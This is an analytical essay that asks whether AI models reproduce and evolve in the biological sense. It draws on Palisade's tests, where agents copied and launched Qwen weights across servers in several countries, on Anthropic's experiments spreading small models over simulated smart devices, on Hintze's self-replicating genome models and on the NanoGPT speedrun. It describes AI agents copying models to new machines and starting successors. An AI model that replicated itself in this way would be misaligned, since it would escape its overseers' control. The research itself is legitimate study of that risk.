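The Claude models in Palisade's tests had no access to their own weights, which Anthropic keeps on servers it controls, so the researchers gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B to copy. The rise in success rate from 6 per cent for Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how much better Claude became at installing Qwen. OpenAI's models had the same task, which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never completed and GPT-5.4 completed in 33 per cent of runs. Two of these figures are easy to confuse with Qwen's own results, because Qwen3.6-27B also scored 33 per cent and the third-generation rate for Qwen3.5-122B was also 6 per cent.

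In these runs, Qwen was the model that reproduced. Claude made the copy, but the numbers in the new file came from the old Qwen file, not from Claude's weights. Claude's role was like that of the enzyme in Spiegelman's experiment, which copied RNA molecules but left no copies of itself.

Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at this task than Qwen3.5-122B, but the copies of Qwen it installed would not inherit its ability. If Claude set up Qwen on a second machine and left it to continue, the next attempt would presumably succeed at something like Qwen's rate of 19 per cent. A better Claude would produce more copies of Qwen for one generation, but after that only differences among the copied models could affect which of them spread. Claude's choices do leave traces, such as how it arranged the files and start-up scripts, but these traces don't make the copies Claude's offspring.

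On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments by Zhou and Freeman (2026), who warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In the main test, an agent had to spread a model through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 reached seven in the other trial and that the model it was spreading had only 8 billion parameters.

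GLM-5.2 was thus not copying itself. It was too large for the imitation devices, and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. In another Anthropic test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware, but that model was Llama 3.1-8B, according to 华尔街见闻. The warning concerns a future case in which a single model directs the copying and is itself copied. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

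In their remaining experiment, the researchers themselves split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, each with too little memory to hold it all. It ran at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. The 15 boxes together held one copy, so counting infected devices would greatly exaggerate how often such a model had reproduced.

Parentage can be unclear even when a model installs its own weights. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from the website Hugging Face instead of copying the file on its own machine. A model could do the same with its own weights. The new file would be identical to the model's own but would not be a replicate of it on Godfrey-Smith's definition, because the model's own file would have played no part in causing the resemblance. The two files would be siblings, both copied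 from the one on the website. If someone had altered the model's weights beforehand, the change would appear in a direct copy but not in a downloaded one.

### What the machines contribute

A weight file on a disk does nothing on its own, so models seem to be scaffolded reproducers in Godfrey-Smith's sense. The table below compares what a model needs to become a working copy with what a bacterium and a virus need.

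| Requirement | What it contributes | Bacterium | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power for computing, storage and transfer | Extracts energy from its food | Uses the cell's energy supply |
| Chips | Memory for the weights, and the arithmetic that produces each word | Builds its own molecular machinery | Uses the cell's machinery to make proteins |
| Operating system | Copies files, sends them to other machines and starts programs | Copies its DNA and divides with its own enzymes | Relies on the cell, although many viruses supply some enzymes |
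| Inference software | Turns the stored numbers into a running model | Reads its own genes | Relies on the cell to read its genes |

A model that copies its own weights spreads to existing computers without making new ones, much as a virus spreads through existing cells. A dividing bacterium, by contrast, gives each daughter cell both working machinery and the genes for making more. The computers must also be suitable, just as a virus can infect only certain kinds of cell. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes of disk space and ran on two high-end GPUs, which rules out most computers.

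On this evidence the models are closer to viruses than to bacteria, but they differ from viruses in two ways. Palisade's agents set up the inference software themselves, so only the electricity, chips and operating system had to be in place already. The running model also found the files, chose a way to transfer them and dealt with errors as they came up, whereas a virus can't change its method when a cell lacks something it needs.

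In the run across four countries, each agent passed on the original prompt along with the weights, and that prompt contained the instruction to copy itself. Without the instruction, the newly installed model would have done nothing until someone gave it a task. Air and colleagues cite a finding by AISI that models made no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, so the instruction was probably essential. The scaffolded reproducer in that run was therefore a package of weights, inference software, harness and prompt, in which both the weights and the prompt were replicators.

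### The objection that others do the work

Some critics deny that any of this counts as self-replication. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the AI programs and that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread. One could also argue that the machinery replicates the model, rather than the model replicating itself, since people built the chips, wrote the operating system and pay for the electricity.

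The usual reply is that needing outside help can't rule out reproduction, because every organism relies on an environment it did not make. Humans need vitamin C from food because their bodies can't produce it. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs what its host has digested.

That reply is sound, but it would also apply to a page on a photocopier, which relies on its environment for everything except the pattern of ink. The tapeworm differs from the page because its own features affect how many offspring it leaves. A photocopier copies a poem and a tax form equally well, whereas differences between models strongly affected the results of Palisade's tests. On the same type of chip and with the same harness, Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 of its runs and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Selection needs differences of this kind, regardless of who built the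 servers.

The critics are still right about some of the experiments. GLM-5.2 directed the spread of another model from a server that was never part of the copy, so that test did not show a model replicating itself. In most of Palisade's tests of successive copies, the researchers' software started each generation and the copying would have stopped without it, so Kurtzer's complaint about launching would apply to those tests too. It does not apply to the run across four countries, in which each agent started its successor. The complaint that people told the programs to spread is also weaker for that run, because after the first machine the instruction came from the previous copy.

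### Imposed conditions that become traits

Ecological scaffolding differs from scaffolded reproduction because it starts with things that cannot yet reproduce.

Suppose bacteria live on separate patches of food, such as reeds in a pond. A single cell settles on each patch and multiplies. At regular intervals, wind or water carries single cells away to found new patches. The patches differ, some send out more founders, and each new patch resembles its source because it grew from one of the source's cells. The patches therefore meet Lewontin's three conditions, although no patch has any means of reproducing. If the food were spread evenly through the pond, the patches would immediately stop being units of selection.

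While the arrangement lasts, selection among patches can work against selection among cells. Fast-growing cells always beat slow-growing ones on a shared patch. But if the next dispersal comes late, a patch of fast growers runs out of food and most of its cells die, while a patch of slow growers still has many cells to send out. In simulations with 64 patches, cells evolved slower growth when dispersal was late and faster growth when it was early.

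A cycle imposed on organisms can later become one of their own traits. In one experiment, researchers kept lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in separate glass vessels and made each line alternate between forming a mat and producing cells that disperse. After ten rounds, the most successful line had evolved a simple genetic switch that moved it between the two phases fairly reliably, so its genes now partly controlled the cycle that the researchers had imposed.

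In Palisade's first tests, the researchers' software launched each new generation. In a later variant the agent did this itself, succeeding in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B. This made the agent more self-sufficient, but the change came from the researchers rewriting the prompt and did not evolve in a lineage. For ecological scaffolding to make AI agents more self-sufficient, some copies would have to take over more of the process than others, leave more descendants as a result and pass the difference on.

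Exact copying of weights can't supply such differences, but other parts of the package can vary. In Anthropic's tests, some small models left later copies notes on how to set up a model on a new device. Nolan reports that success at this task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The later copies had therefore inherited something useful that was not in their weights. Selection may not have caused the rise, because the average would also go up if every line improved its notes and all left equally many descendants. To find out whether selection played a part, researchers would have to start lines with different notes and count the working copies each line left.

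## A language model that trains its own offspring: Hintze's experiments

Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that a model that reproduces by copying its own weight file can replicate but cannot evolve, because an exact copy gives selection nothing new to act on. Hintze therefore looked for ways a language model could reproduce with heritable errors. In the main experiments, the parent writes out a program that trains a new model from scratch, so the offspring inherits none of the parent's weights.

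### Instructions with two uses

The design goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A machine that contains a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan of that plan, and so on without end. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann solved this by keeping the plan separate from the machinery and using it twice. A builder reads the plan and constructs whatever it describes. A copier duplicates the plan without interpreting it. A control unit runs the builder, then the copier, puts the copied plan into the new machine and releases that machine. If the plan describes the builder, copier and control unit, the new machine can reproduce in the same way.

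According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann set aside trivial cases of self-reproduction, such as growing crystals, and required that his machines be able to pass on mutations as well as copy themselves.

Von Neumann's posthumous book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains why the copier works from a description and not from the machine itself. Copying requires probing each part, which could set off an active machine and change it. A description is static, and so is a weight file on a disk, which is why agents can copy their weight files without a separate description. But a language model normally cannot read its own weights while it runs. It can produce text, so Hintze made the description a text, called the genome.

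One generation works as follows:

1. A controlling program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a Python program in an empty folder. This produces a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer. It builds a small network with random weights and trains it to produce one particular text, the genome, after the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the trained model that prompt, and the model writes out a text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. This text is the offspring's genome, and the box starts again with it.

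The genome is both the program that builds the offspring and the text that the offspring memorises. Each folder is sealed off, so an offspring cannot take its parent's weights, and everything it inherits has to pass through the text. The copier in von Neumann's machine could duplicate any instructions it received, but each of Hintze's models can write out only the text it has learned, and every generation has to learn it again.

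The copying is inexact because the model's output is partly random. For each position in the text, the model gives every possible byte v a score z(v), and the box picks a byte at random with probability proportional to e^z(v). Even after good training, the wrong bytes keep a small share of the probability, and each one the box picks is a mutation in the offspring's genome.

### Copies of copies

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which is 1,791 bytes long and trains a network of about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies of the parent. If errors are equally likely at every byte, the error rate is roughly one byte in 5,000.

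All 17 inexact copies failed to reproduce. In one of them, the program saved its trained model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", the name the box required. Von Neumann had expected changes to the instructions to be generally lethal. But he noted that if the instructions also described an extra device that the machine built alongside its offspring, a change to that part would alter the device and leave the ability to reproduce intact.

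Hintze's first genome had no spare part of this kind, so nearly any error broke it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one working offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of that mutant's offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. This is clean evidence of heredity. Like birdsong, the misspelling alternated between two forms, in this case text and a pattern of weights, and survived each conversion.

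The text, which amounts to a complete training recipe, is therefore the part that replicates. The weights are more like a body that each generation grows anew, and Hintze compares training to an organism's development. This case fits well with Griesemer's requirement that offspring develop the ability to reproduce.

Claude Opus 5.5 is not an ancestor of these small models, because the genome does not describe Opus and none of Opus's weights went into them. Hintze also gave the box's rules to other large models and asked each to write a genome. Five of nine flagship models and two of seven mid-sized open-weight models wrote one whose offspring reproduced in turn, but none of eighteen models run locally did. The models that succeeded designed a replicator but were not its ancestors, just as Claude only installed Qwen in Palisade's tests.

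### A population of poor copiers

The first genome copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze had another made that copied itself less accurately. The new genome included 48 comment lines, called genes, which the trainer read as simple arithmetic. They set the network's width, the learning rate (the size of each training step's correction) and a few other settings. An error in a gene usually changed a setting slightly without breaking the program. The learning rate started very low, so the models memorised badly and only about 5.5 per cent of offspring were exact copies.

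A population of 100 of these organisms then competed for computing power. In each generation every organism had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Its own training used up part of this, C, and each offspring cost a further one trillion. The number of offspring k was therefore

k = 40 − C, rounded down to a whole number,

and it was zero if training used the whole budget or left a working model unfinished. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 of them at random for the next generation.

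| Genome | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted the line break between two genes, which made both genes unreadable. The first mutation widened the network slightly, and the second raised the learning rate two and a half times. The first increased the compute needed for training and so reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because six times as many of those offspring were exact.

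The population nearly died out early on. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked. By generation 16 there were 88 working organisms, all with both mutations, and on average 92 per cent of their offspring were exact copies. By the same rough calculation as before, errors had fallen from about one byte in 950 to one in 33,000. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, and nobody had specified which settings were better. Because this was a single population, the result shows that such evolution can happen, but not how often it would.

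In an earlier population with the same ancestor, the box selected parents in proportion to how little training they did, regardless of whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that had destroyed its own genes, and so hardly trained its model at all, filled 99 of the 100 parental places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population was extinct by generation 18. The mutant was by far the fittest organism of its generation if all offspring are counted, but its fitness was zero if only offspring that can reproduce are counted. The extinction is a good reason to prefer the second measure.

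Selection for speed does not have to end this way. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) had networks learn to write out the code that trained them. At most 16 of these programs ran at a time, with new ones replacing the oldest. Over 500 programs, the average time to make a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. A program produced offspring only after it had learned its own code, so one that finished quickly without learning anything produced none.

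### Adaptation in one part, drift in the rest

Organisms do more than copy themselves, so Hintze next added other content to the genome. These experiments followed single lines of descent. At each step, a program compared some of the current organism's children and continued with the best one, even if it was worse than the parent.

One genome carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot between its sensors, so it must remember what it has seen to tell the two sizes apart. The controller is a string of 64 letters, each setting what the agent does in one situation. It resembles von Neumann's extra device, because its letters can change without affecting reproduction.

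The first controller got 47.5 per cent of the trials right, about as many as a random one. Within 8 steps the lineage passed 77.5 per cent, the highest score possible without memory. At step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one GPU, it had a perfect controller that used memory.

This worked because the genome varied the controller far more than anything else. Its trainer showed each new model eight versions of the genome, each with about one in sixteen of the controller's letters replaced at random. The model therefore learned to vary those 64 letters much more than the rest of the text. A typical offspring differed from its parent in about four letters of the controller, and 16 out of 20 offspring were identical to the parent everywhere else. Hintze calls this part of the trainer a self-mutator and compares it to the highly mutable stretches of DNA in some disease-causing bacteria. The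 language model added no skill at the game, since the search went about as fast when a program mutated the controller directly, without a language model.

Content that did not affect fitness decayed. A second genome carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and the first model answered questions about all of them. Fitness depended on accurate and efficient copying, but not on the answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines contained errors and the model could answer 84 of the questions.

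A third genome carried an abridged story by Ambrose Bierce about a chess-playing machine, which the models copied but never used. The story lost its title and some of its words, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Hintze treats all of this as drift, but selection may also have favoured the deletions, because a shorter genome takes less computation to copy and fitness in this lineage was higher for models that used less. As the computation needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, the lineage lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate each part of a text to earlier parts but is not needed to recite one memorised text.

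Even the copying machinery decayed where selection did not preserve it. In the game-playing lineage, selection depended only on the score, as long as the organism could still reproduce. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and another at step 97 damaged the self-mutator, which could no longer write three of the controller's twelve letters.

### Weights as genome, program as phenotype

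Hintze then reversed the roles. In this design, the weights are the genome, and the text the model writes is its phenotype, the set of traits through which an organism interacts with its environment.

As before, the box prompts the model for a text and runs it as a program. This time the program loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. An error in the text can ruin the organism that wrote it or disrupt how it makes offspring, but the offspring inherits the weights, not the text, and writes its own. A mutation in the weights persists, but it matters only if it changes what the model writes.

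The text also contained a controller for the same game, and this time the box selected parents by their scores. An organism whose program worked had fitness 1.2^c, where c was the number of trials out of 80 that its controller got right, so each extra success raised fitness by 20%. The ancestor had 10,761 weights and got half the trials right.

Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so offspring had about one changed weight on average. At the lowest rate, only about one offspring in 30 had any change.

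Most populations at the highest rate died out in a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. Code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes in the text, so a mutation that changed the text was likely to damage the program. The populations at lower rates decayed more slowly. At every rate the surviving organisms improved somewhat and then stalled, with average scores of 57 to 60 per cent. No population came near the perfect controller that the text genome had reached in 107 steps. Random changes to the weights altered both the controller and the copying program, whereas the self-mutator had changed only the controller.

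A network's ability to copy itself may also trade off against its ability to do other tasks. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) reports this trade-off in a network trained to output its own weights while performing a second task.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate stopped mutating and so escaped meltdown. In each of them, nearly every working organism wrote a "#" in the middle of the line of code meant to alter the weights. Python treats anything after that sign as a comment, so the program skipped the alteration and saved an exact copy. The same two-character change arose independently in all twelve.

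Organisms that never mutated spread because they lost no offspring to harmful mutations. If mutations kill a quarter of an ordinary organism's offspring, one that never mutates and has the same score leaves a third more working offspring. An ordinary organism that got one more trial right would gain only a fifth more offspring, so it would still leave fewer than the one that never mutates. It would need to get two more trials right to leave more, and improvements of that kind were rare.

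Hintze tried to prevent the freezing by giving zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either because they melted down or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

### Why exact copying ends evolution

Lewontin's first condition is variation. If the members of a population are identical and every copy is exact, selection has no differences to favour, however fast the members multiply. If the population starts with several variants and copying is still exact, selection can only choose among those variants, as when a company keeps dropping its least popular checkpoint.

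The argument that exact copying stops evolution holds only for weights that nobody alters. People can fine-tune a copy before it spreads further, and any notes passed on with the weights can still vary.

The frozen populations support the stronger claim that evolution tends to produce exact copying. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, found the same tendency in Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs. The mutation rate that led to the greatest long-run fitness was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When they let the rate evolve, it ended far below that, even in populations that had started above it. They then had organisms with the best long-run rate compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The organisms that never mutated drove the others extinct in all 50 contests,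 in fewer than 40 generations each.

This happens because harmful mutations reduce the number of surviving offspring at once, while the benefits of a rare good mutation may come many generations later. Engineers who use artificial evolution to solve problems have seen the same effect. According to *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (2022), when each candidate solution carries its own evolvable mutation rate, the rates tend to shrink and progress stops too early.

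Living things are under similar pressure but still mutate. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not eliminated mutation altogether. The essay *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) gives two current answers. One is that greater accuracy has drawbacks, such as the time and energy that repair takes. The other is the drift barrier. Once the mutation rate is low, a further small reduction brings so little benefit that chance outweighs selection, especially in small populations.

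Neither obstacle did much to keep the mutation rate in Hintze's models above zero. A computer copies a file exactly with no extra work, and skipping the mutation step takes less computation than carrying it out. The drift barrier matters when accuracy improves in small steps, but adding a single "#" cut the mutation rate from one changed weight per offspring to zero. The benefit was large and immediate, so selection could act on it even in a population of 100.

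Two of the genomes in Hintze's study avoid copying errors almost entirely, although Hintze suggests that a model which reproduces by writing out a text cannot avoid them, since its output is random by construction. The genome by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol trains its network until every correct byte has a probability of at least 97.5 per cent, or odds of about 39 to 1. It then multiplies all the scores by 16. Because a byte's probability is proportional to e^z, where z is its score, this raises the odds to the sixteenth power, to more than 10^25 to 1, and errors practically disappear. Google's Gemini 4 Argon used a similar trick. Schmidgall's networks avoided errors more simply, by always writing the most probable character, so Schmidgall had to program mutations in separately before anything could evolve.

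Freezing is not inevitable, however. Clune and colleagues found that mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value when a population could reach higher fitness through a series of improvements, but fell too low when it had to pass through worse variants first. Program code is a severe case of the latter, because most small changes break it. Small changes were less likely to break the game controller, which may be why its lineage could keep varying for 107 steps. But Hintze stopped following that lineage once its score was perfect, when no further change to the controller could improve it.

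### Small models in a helpful box

The models in these experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters and did little except recite one text. When Hintze had a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, train a new model on its own output, the child learned to copy the genome well but recovered only part of its parent's knowledge. Evolution in the small models is therefore weak evidence about whether capable models could evolve in the same way.

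People and a much larger AI also designed every starting point. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestors and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction. For the weights-as-genome ancestor, Hintze chose settings that let it replicate reliably and kept most of its mutants alive. The study leaves open how a replicator of this sort could arise without a designer.

The box also ran each program, started each training run, prompted each model and picked its output byte by byte. Palisade's agents needed much less help on their run across four countries. Hintze's models are scaffolded reproducers with an unusually large scaffold, and the objection that researchers' software keeps launching the next generation applies fully to them.

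Hintze gives the usual reply that organisms need outside help too, and adds that the box treats all genomes alike and never inspects them. This is convincing for the population of 100, where organisms succeeded only by leaving more working copies within a fixed budget. It does not hold for the game-playing experiments, which used selective breeding. The box read each controller, scored it with a researcher's formula and used the score to select which ones reproduced.

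## Training recipes as the inherited part: the NanoGPT speedrun

Hintze's small models passed on a text, and each generation trained new weights from it. The NanoGPT speedrun works similarly, except that people and AI agents, rather than the models being trained, copy the text. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Whoever sets a record publishes the training script, and the next contestant copies it, changes something and trains a new network from random weights.

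### From 45 minutes to under 7 seconds

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), by the contest's founder, asks contestants to use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. At a loss of 3.28, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens in the sample is e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27.

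Under the February 2025 rules, contestants could change anything except the training and test text, but they could not use certain compiler settings. They also had to run their script enough times to show, at p < 0.01, that its average loss was no higher than 3.28.

The first script, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others, took 45 minutes to reproduce the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Nearly 100 records later, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds. The first four changes below come from Jordan's list of records and the last two from Brunborg's.

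| Date | Change to the script | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate and a new way to encode word order | 45 min | 31.4 min |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 31.4 min | 24.9 min |
| November 2024 | Attention over much longer stretches of text, with faster software | 7.2 min | 5.03 min |
| January 2025 | A tighter limit on the model's scores (15 instead of 30) | 3.57 min | 3.4 min |
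| May 2026 | An adjustable correction to the attention layers | 81.8 s | 81.2 s |
| October 2026 | Hints from a lookup table of training text | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

Training became about 400 times faster, although a change in the timing rules in early 2025 makes that figure approximate.

The May 2026 record came from a small change of about 15 lines. According to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), three students at Yale tried a couple of dozen changes, each on its own copy of the current script, and most made it worse. The successful one adapted a published technique that removes information from an attention layer's output when the network already has that information elsewhere. With the technique at full strength, the model narrowly missed the target loss, so the students let training set the strength separately in each part of the layer, starting from zero.

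Starting from zero meant the altered network initially behaved exactly like the original. djdumpling generalizes from this that it is easier to improve a network by adding a part than by replacing one, because a replacement has to beat a part that other contestants have tuned for months.

Lewontin's conditions hold for these scripts. Contestants try different versions, copy the fastest one and keep nearly all of its lines.

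### Selection for fast development

This suggests a simple parallel with biology, in which the recipe is the genotype, training is development and the trained network is the phenotype. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) also treats training as development. On this view, the thousands of small corrections in a training run are part of one model's growth, and evolution happens only across a series of models.

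In the speedrun, however, the trait under selection is training speed. Every record has to reach the same loss, so by the contest's measure the finished network is no better than it was in May 2024. A breeder would be selecting in the same way by keeping whichever flies matured soonest, provided the adults reached a certain size. Some records only made the chips do the same calculations faster. After the Yale students' record, for example, someone rewrote the formula for their correction to get the same result in less time, cutting the record from 76.26 to 75.96 seconds.

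The interactor is therefore the whole training run, including the network it produces. An organism normally helps to pass on the genes that built it, and Hintze's models could leave offspring only if they could write out their genome. A speedrun network affects later runs only through its loss, which helps contestants decide whether to copy the script. This is enough for selection among scripts, even though one network is not the parent of the next.

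### How much the recipe fixes

A recipe can serve as a genotype only if different recipes produce reliably different results. One way to test this is to run the same script repeatedly with different random numbers. The Yale students ran the script they had inherited ten times on their own machine, starting from different weights each time. The loss averaged 3.27941, with a standard deviation of 0.00145, so chance made little difference to overall skill.

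Small improvements can still be hard to detect. The students first shortened training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410 without changing anything else, and over ten runs the average loss rose to 3.28316, which was too high. With their correction added, ten runs of the shorter training averaged 3.27865. These figures allow a rough estimate of what biologists call broad-sense heritability, H², the share of variation in a trait that comes from differences in genotype. Across the two sets of shorter runs, the variance between recipes was about 5.1 millionths and the average variance within a recipe about 1.0 millionth:

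H² = 5.1 / (5.1 + 1.0) ≈ 0.84

So the recipe accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation. The figure is specific to those two recipes. The students' final script beat the original, longer one by only 0.00076 on loss, because they had used most of their improvement to shorten the training. Someone who compared one run of each would have found the new script better only about two times in three.

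The rule about repeated runs protects the contest from such luck. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by the average milk yield of many daughters.

Loss is an average over more than ten million tokens, so two networks with the same loss could still know different facts or respond differently to an unusual question. The ten runs show that the recipe closely determines overall skill, but they are not evidence that it determines every trait.

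Training time also depends on the machine. The inherited script took 80.4 seconds on the students' machine, which had newer chips, compared with about 81.8 seconds for the official record. That gap is more than twice the students' improvement, so training times are a fair way to compare recipes only when contestants use the same hardware.

### When AI agents edit the recipe

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it and keeps the change if the loss falls. Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* that agents also made 110 changes in 12 hours to nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small chatbots, and lowered the loss without slowing training.

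The company Prime Intellect ran a larger test on a version of the speedrun in which contestants improve the rule for adjusting the weights so as to reach the target in fewer training steps. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 AI models. Claude Fable 5 ranks first in the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. In 8.7 days it cut the number of steps needed to 2,726, closing about 82 per cent of the gap to the human record.

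In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one important early intervention, they had to repeat an instruction to keep improving on each new record, which the agents had overlooked. The agents were trying only to beat the initial target of 3,500 steps, but improvement can accumulate only if each success becomes the next starting point.

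The agents produce variants and help select among them, but they are not ancestors of the resulting networks, just as Claude was not an ancestor of the copies of Qwen it installed.

People and agents do not change scripts at random, and Dalla Riva calls such directed changes Lamarckian. They still fit Lewontin's conditions, which do not require variation to be random. Any improvement is therefore due both to selection and to whoever thought of the change. Selection still contributed a lot in the Yale project, because most of the students' ideas failed.

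Developers also copy techniques from one script to another. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that many recent improvements to nanochat had originated in the speedrun. Companies have used Muon to train far larger models, including Kimi K2. This copying resembles the exchange of genes between bacterial species, and it makes the complete script a less obvious choice of replicator. Each speedrun script holds the record only until someone beats it, whereas Muon persisted through dozens of later scripts and spread to other projects, much as Dawkins's genes outlast the organisms that carry them.

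### A population of recipes

The speedrun normally has one parent at a time, the current record. Dalla Riva tested selection in a population of tiny language models whose recipes differed only in one number, α, between 0 and 1. The models trained on code from a textbook on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and α was the share of that code that kept its brackets. At α = 0, all the brackets were removed.

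The models were trained only to predict the next token, with no labels showing whether the brackets balanced. The test used unseen code and measured how much better a model predicted the correct version than the same code with its brackets scrambled. Models with α = 0 scored −0.002, effectively zero. The score rose to 0.46 at α = 0.1 and 0.78 at α = 1.

In each generation, the models with better test results were more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherited α. Over 25 generations, the average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89. It rose similarly in a second experiment, from 0.46 to 0.92, but this is weaker evidence because the training text contained the labels that the models later had to give in the test.

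Selection in the first experiment acted on how trained models handled brackets, not directly on α. Each model acquired this trait through training, while the recipe carried the difference from parent to offspring. This is a very simple case of the distinction between genotype and phenotype. Most of the benefit came from the first tenth of bracketed code, so selection among recipes that already had plenty of it must have been fairly weak.

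Dalla Riva doesn't claim that the AI industry works like this. The theory assumes that success means roughly the same thing from one generation to the next, which is more plausible in a laboratory population than in a commercial market.

### Whether a dataset is genotype or environment

Because α describes the training data, the data in this experiment were partly an inherited trait. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalla Riva treats training text as an "ecology", the surroundings that determine which distinctions a model learns to make. Data can play either role, depending on what varies in the population.

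All speedrun contestants have to train on the same collection of web text, FineWeb. Nearly everything a network learns comes from that text, but FineWeb can't explain why one script beats another, so in the contest it is part of the environment. Similarly, flies need oxygen to develop, but oxygen doesn't explain why some flies in a bottle have red eyes and others white.

A run in January 2025 came close to changing this. The contestant replaced the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and trained a model in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time. Jordan listed the run as interesting but outside the rules, which required the tokens to stay the same. If the rules had allowed it, later scripts could have inherited the new tokeniser, and the tokeniser would have become part of the recipe instead of part of the environment.

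The same test works for a dataset that many recipes use. If one line of models always trains on dataset A and another always trains on dataset B, the difference between datasets is heritable, but if developers switch freely between A and B, a model's ancestry is a poor predictor of its data. The dataset can also have its own line of descent, since people copy datasets, filter them and release new versions. Similarly, a child can inherit gut bacteria from its mother, and those bacteria also reproduce separately from the child.

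Models also contribute to the environment, because text they write ends up in later training data. Dalla Riva calls this niche construction, the biological term for cases like beavers building dams that affect later generations. If every developer can use the text, this is not heredity in Lewontin's sense, because a model's descendants gain no more from it than its rivals' descendants do.

Data and model are harder to separate in Brunborg's record. The script uses 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which tokens tend to follow particular short sequences, and gives the network the most common continuations as hints. The test sample includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only a few times in the table and that the network most likely never trained on. Its loss on passages like these was 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a network without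 hints. Much of the ability to predict these passages is therefore in the table, and someone who copied only the weights would lose it.

### The argument that genes have no special role

Developmental systems theorists such as Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray object to treating any one resource as the blueprint for an organism. Besides genes, an organism inherits the chemistry of the egg cell, and often a nest, parental care and a suitable habitat. All of these contribute to its development, and the theorists argue that the whole life cycle is what recurs from one generation to the next.

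The speedrun offers them some support. The seventh record came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. The choice of version affected success, and later contestants could copy that choice along with the rest of the script, even though a library written by other people for other purposes looks like part of the environment.

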